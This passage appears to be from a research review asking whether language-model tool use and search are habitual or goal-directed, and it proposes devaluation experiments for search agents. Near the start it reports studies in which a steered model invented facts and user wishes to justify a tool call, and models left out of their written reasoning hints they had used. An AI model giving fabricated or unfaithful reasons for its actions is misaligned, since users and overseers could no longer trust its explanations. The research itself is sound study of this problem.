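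Other research suggests that models sometimes decide whether to call a tool before they give their reasons. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, trained probes to predict whether two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, would call a tool. The probes scored above 0.9 before the models had written any reasoning. When the researchers pushed the models' hidden states towards or away from a call, the strongest setting reversed 11% to 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and the direction.

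When researchers pushed a model to change its decision about calling a tool, its reasoning usually changed to fit the new decision. For example, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" when the only available tool set the volume. Qwen3-4B normally explained that it could not play music, but when pushed towards a call, it gave reasons for setting the volume to 100 and did so. On one benchmark, two other models judged cases in which such a push had made Qwen3-4B call a tool. They agreed on how to classify 58 cases, and in 53 of those, Qwen3-4B had made up facts or user wishes to justify the call.

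These results are limited evidence about ordinary reasoning. The early prediction has the same weakness as the probes for need, because the prompt often makes it obvious whether any tool fits the request. Esakkiraja and colleagues also kept intervening while the model wrote, so the experiment doesn't show that a decision made beforehand determines the outcome. And a model that invents reasons under artificial interference may still give honest ones without it.

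In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model that decides whether to intervene showed the opposite order. Before the model started reasoning, and for most of its reasoning, a probe predicted the decision hardly better than the text alone did. By the end, the probe scored 0.976. When the model answered without reasoning, its decision was readable from the start. So some models seem to decide as they reason, at least when the answer isn't obvious from the prompt.

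A model's written reasons can also leave out what influenced it. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites a finding by Chen and colleagues that models mentioned a hint in their reasoning less than 20% of the time when they had used it. Similarly, a model might search because the question contains a date but write only about its uncertainty. Researchers can also misread the reasons. According to *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026), the measured rate at which agents contradicted their stated conclusions varied about tenfold with the method used to extract those conclusions from the text.

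The direct way to test whether a stated reason matters is to change it and see whether the action changes. Sun and colleagues did something similar by writing the first sentence of each reply themselves. As they raised the probe's threshold, more replies began by saying that the model could manage without a tool. Qwen3-4B's calls on the 2,250 tasks fell from 2,216 to 657. Llama-3.3-70B's fell only from 2,976 to 2,804, so it must often have said that it needed no tool and then called one. In Qwen3-4B, a written judgement could control whether the model called a tool, even though the model hadn't reached that judgement itself. For Llama-3.3-70B, such a sentence is poor evidence of what the model will do, and even weaker evidence of why.

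## Testing a search agent by making the information worthless

Outcome devaluation tests whether a model keeps searching once nobody wants the answer any more, while the search engine still works and each call deducts almost nothing. This rules out two explanations that other tests leave open. A model that keeps searching when each call deducts points may value the answer more than the points, and one that keeps searching with a broken tool may expect the tool to recover.

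### Cost, broken links and worthless results

Suppose someone phones a bookshop every morning to ask whether a novel has arrived. If the phone company raises the price of a call, the caller should stop only if the new price exceeds what the answer is worth. If the shop starts giving random answers, the caller should stop after noticing this, unless they expect the answers to improve. If a friend gives the caller the novel, the caller no longer needs the answer, so any further calls look like habit.

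Experiments on language models have mostly added a cost or broken the link between a call and useful results.

| What changes | Does a search still bring the information? | Does anyone still want it? | Experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Yes | Yes | The waiting costs of You and colleagues, the discounted prizes of Ding and colleagues, the price per call in Zhang and colleagues |
| Link (contingency degradation) | No | Yes | The failing source in Zhang and colleagues, Search-R1's training with a broken search engine, the unhelpful tools of Paturi and colleagues |
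| Result (outcome devaluation) | Yes | No | No complete test |

Rats in such tests still get their food without pressing a lever, but these agents got nothing useful from their tools, so they had some reason to keep trying.

In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents three groups of interchangeable tools for handling scheduling requests over 90 turns. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and Ye changed which one without telling the agents. After a switch to a group that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 completed the task on 87% of turns and three other models on 39% to 66%. GPT-5.5 did this partly by calling all three groups on about half of those turns, so its extra calls made it more likely to reach the working group. The other models were more rigid, using the same combination of groups on every turn in 50% to 66% of the periods that Ye examined,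 compared with 9% for GPT-5.5.

Ye then instructed the agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score for directing calls to the working group of tools rose from 0.14 to 0.86 on a scale from 0 to 1, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 0.38 to 0.74, while the other two agents' scores barely changed. The rigid routines resemble habits, but the agents needed a working tool throughout, so the experiment can't show whether they would have stopped calling tools if the result had become worthless.

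### The closest experiments so far

No published experiment seems to have run a full devaluation test on a trained search agent. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, came close by giving agents the information before they began to search. The agents answered difficult research questions using a fixed library of about 100,000 documents, with up to 20 rounds of searching and reading. In one version of the experiment, their instructions already contained excerpts that answered the question.

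With these excerpts, Qwen3.5-35B made about eight searches per question, roughly half as many as in the other versions, and answered correctly in 44 of 50 runs. Nemotron-3-Nano-30B answered correctly in only 21 of 51 runs. In 19 runs, it used all 20 rounds and then gave no answer, even when asked for one with the search tool removed. With the same excerpts but no search tool from the start, it was right 89% of the time, so it could usually find the answer in them. Having a search tool seems to have made it much worse at using information it already had.

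The excerpts didn't make further searching pointless, so what looks like habit here may not be. Nobody told the agents that the excerpts were reliable or sufficient, and calls carried no penalty, so a careful agent might have checked them. Nemotron also had trouble finishing in general. It ran out of rounds without a usable answer in 106 of 203 runs across all versions of the experiment, a higher rate than with the excerpts.

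An experiment in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* made an instrumental subgoal worthless, though it didn't involve search. GPT-OSS-20B had to cross a grid to reach a goal, and it needed a key to open a door on the way. It picked up the key in every run. When the researchers removed the door, the model still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one contained a useless key, it picked up the key 67% of the time.

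The model mostly ignored the key when fetching it meant a detour, but was still drawn to it. The researchers had not trained the model to fetch keys in this grid, so the attraction must have come from earlier training, perhaps on text about games where keys are always worth having. A devaluation test of a search agent would need to start with an agent that has a known history of being rewarded for searching.

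### A design from research on compulsion

In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber propose a fuller test for studying compulsive behaviour, in which a person repeats an action despite its unwanted consequences. Nobody has yet run this test. Gillan and colleagues had found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder often kept responding for rewards after learning that those rewards were now worthless, and did so more often than healthy participants.

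This result has two competing explanations. One is excess habit, in which repetition has made the link from cue to response so strong that it overrides the person's goals. The other is weak goal-directed control, caused by the person's poor knowledge of which response earns which outcome.

To compare these accounts in a machine, experimenters would reward an agent for responding to cues. They would train one copy briefly and an identical copy for much longer. They would then make an outcome worthless, either by telling the agent it was worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent. As with the rats, the agent would get no feedback during the test. The experimenters would also check whether the agent knew which response earned which outcome. Finally, they would disable the network's direct pathway from cue to response.

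The table gives the predictions for an agent that keeps responding for a worthless outcome.

| Test | Excess habit | Weak goal-directed control |
|---|---|---|
| Brief or long training | Only the long-trained copy keeps responding | Both copies keep responding about equally |
| Knowledge of what each response earns | Intact | Impaired |
| Silencing the path from cue to response | The agent stops responding for the worthless outcome | The agent keeps responding for it |

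A search agent might therefore fail a devaluation test because it has poorly learned what its searches return, rather than because it has a strong habit. In that case, teaching it what its searches return would be a better remedy than training it to search less.

### More training does not reliably create a habit

The comparison of brief and long training assumes that enough practice can produce a habit, which has been surprisingly hard to show in people. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts. In one, students pressed foot pedals to avoid mild electric shocks to their wrists. Some had two practice trials with each warning signal and others had 33. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist and told the students that this wrist would receive no more shocks. The extra practice did not make the students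 more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. In two of the other attempts, the researchers tried to repeat the only published human experiment that had found such an effect.

De Wit and colleagues think their failures to create habits support the view that compulsive patients have weak goal-directed control rather than overactive habits. Later researchers have had more success. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports that longer training produced habits in a mobile app game. Yet the more engaged players, who received more training and more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* reports inflexible responding within a single session of about an hour. The amount of practice is evidently a poor guide to whether people form a habit, as it was with rats.

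Reward training can also make a model more flexible. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained small language models from scratch on puzzle games. A key usually opened a chest, but it sometimes jammed, and occasionally the lock had changed so that only a hammer worked. When the lock rarely changed, it was better to try the key again after one failure and to use the hammer after two. Reward training made the models more decisive in both cases, lowering their probability of choosing the hammer from 22% to 10% after one failure and raising it from 56% to 77% after two.

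The result was different when the games used for the models' initial training rarely showed anyone switching to the hammer. When a switch occurred in at most one of every 232 decisions after two failures, none of 90 reward-training runs learned to switch, and the models became even less likely to do so. But with four to eight times as much reward training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. More training therefore removed the rigidity in most runs, the opposite of what a simple version of the excess-habit account predicts. These models were responding to failures, not to a devalued outcome, so the result may not carry over to devaluation.

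Long training can also make a search agent stop searching, which leaves nothing to test. In *MultiAgent-OPD* (2026), researchers rewarded a search agent for correct final answers. The agent skipped searching in 0.5% of runs after 300 training steps and in all runs after 400. Its accuracy fell from 26.0% to 21.8%. An agent like this would not search for information whether it was useful or worthless, so a devaluation test should always include some information that the agent still needs.

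### A version for search agents

The numbers in this example are hypothetical. An agent fills in forms about invented companies, so it can't know the answers from memory. Each form has a space for the year the company was founded and another for the city where it is based. The agent can look up years in one database and cities in another. It earns 1 point for each correct entry and loses 0.02 points for each lookup. The experimenters train one copy of the agent on 500 forms and an identical copy on 50,000.

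The experimenters then tell both copies that the client no longer wants the year and that entering it earns nothing. The form still shows the company's name and the blank space for the year, so the usual cues to look it up remain. The city is still valuable and serves as the comparison. The experimenters shouldn't mention searching, because an agent told not to search might stop only to obey the instruction.

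Alternatively, they could put a verified year in the instructions, so that the agent only has to copy it. This is like letting a rat eat its fill of pellets before the test, another standard way to devalue food. But it is also like giving the rat pellets whether or not it presses the lever, because the agent gets the year without a lookup. This method therefore mixes devaluation with contingency degradation, and it could lead the agent to check the year it was given. Cancelling the request avoids both problems.

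The table shows how many times an agent should look up the year per 100 forms. The agent should look up the city about 100 times in every case.

| What the agent is told | Goal-directed search | Habitual search |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 100 | 100 |
| Each lookup of a year now deducts 0.50 points | 100 | 100 |
| The database of years has closed permanently | 0 | 100 |
| The client no longer wants the year | 0 | 100 |
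| The verified year is in the instructions | 0 | 100 |

Raising the deduction to 0.50 points doesn't distinguish between the two explanations, because a correct year still earns 1 point. Closing the database distinguishes between them only if the agent believes it won't reopen.

Real agents would probably fall between these extremes. Suppose that after the cancellation, the briefly trained copy looks up the year on 5 forms in 100 and the long-trained copy on 70, while both look up the city on 98. Suppose also that in a separate conversation, both correctly state which database holds the year and that the year now earns nothing. Excess habit would produce this pattern. If the briefly trained copy instead looks up the year on 60 forms and the long-trained copy on 65, and both often confuse the two databases, weak goal-directed control is the better explanation. If both copies look up the year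 on only about 5 forms, neither explanation applies, and the searching looks goal-directed.

A search normally returns a page, and the agent may react to what it reads. To test without this feedback, the experimenters could have the agent request all its lookups at once and end the conversation before any results arrive. Each form would start a new conversation, and the agent's parameters would stay fixed, so it could not learn from one form to the next. To study searches later in a task, they could wait until the agent has received one result and then cancel the year.

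The experimenters could also devalue the year without telling the agent. In a separate training phase, the agent would have no databases and would copy both facts from a sheet. Correct cities would still earn a point, but correct years would earn nothing. The databases would then return for the test. Because the training phase never penalises lookups, an agent that stops looking up years in the test has somehow connected those lookups with entries that no longer earn points.

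### Passing or failing for other reasons

Unlike rats, language models are trained on text about habits, which complicates the test. This text includes descriptions of devaluation experiments and of people who are set in their ways, as well as examples of what an assistant does when a client cancels a request. A model might follow the patterns in this text even if reward training had not given it a habit.

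Schulz and Scheuber propose a control called a told copy, which is the same model before the reward training, with the training examples or a description of them in its input. In the company test, the told copy might read the records of several hundred completed forms and then learn that the client no longer wants the year. If it still looks up the year on about 70 forms, as the long-trained copy did, then reading about the searches is enough to produce the behaviour, and the test gives no evidence that reward created a habit. If it looks up the year on only 5, the reward training had an effect that reading the records didn't.

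That second conclusion requires evidence from another task that the told copy can use such a description. Even with that evidence, Schulz and Scheuber consider the comparison fairly weak evidence, because a model may use text in its input differently from what it learned in training. They audited 43 studies of psychiatric or comparable states in machines and found none that ran this control. The control also can't rule out that reward strengthened a character the model had already learned from its training text, such as a tireless researcher. To test for that, experimenters could ask an untrained copy to play the character and see whether it also looks up the year.

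Because the task is simple, an agent could also pass the test for the wrong reason. After the phase in which entering founding years earned nothing, it might avoid anything to do with them without representing what a lookup leads to. The experimenters could detect this by making the year useful for a different purpose. For example, two companies might share a name, so that the agent needs the founding year to find the right city. A goal-directed agent should then look up the year again, even though entering it still earns nothing.

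An agent could also pass without planning, by using a stored map of what usually follows what. Carvalho and colleagues describe an experiment by Momennejad and colleagues that tested which of these methods people use. Participants learned that one starting image led in two steps to $10 and another to $1. They then saw only the second half of each sequence, with either the rewards or the paths swapped. Either change made the other starting image the better choice. A planner should switch after either one, but an agent with a stored map should switch only when the rewards change, because its map still contains the old paths. People adapted to both changes but did better when the rewards changed, which suggests that they combine the two methods.

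In the company test, the experimenters could swap the contents of the two databases and show the agent the swapped pages without letting it choose a database. A planner would look for the city in the database that used to hold years, while an agent with a stored map would go to the one that used to hold cities. An agent might fail this test but stop looking up years when the client cancelled them. That agent would not be searching by pure reflex, because its choice depended on what it expected to get.

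Silencing the path from cue to response is the hardest part of the design, because the intervention must not stop the model from searching altogether. Researchers can already change a model's decision to ask for help or call a tool by altering its hidden state, as You and colleagues did with activation patching. Suppose again that the long-trained copy looks up the cancelled year on 70 forms and the city on 98. If silencing the path lowers these counts to 8 and 95, a habit was probably overriding the model's ability to choose useful searches. Counts of 8 and 10 would reveal little, because the intervention would have suppressed nearly all searching.

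Schulz and Scheuber acknowledge that researchers can rarely tell the components of current networks apart in this way, because the networks' internal representations are entangled. Research on people has the same limitation, and de Wit and colleagues note that devaluation tasks measure only the balance between habit and goal-directed control. If researchers had no pathway they could silence, the test would have to rely on the agents' behavior. Continued searching for a cancelled answer would then be evidence of a trained habit only if the told copy stopped.
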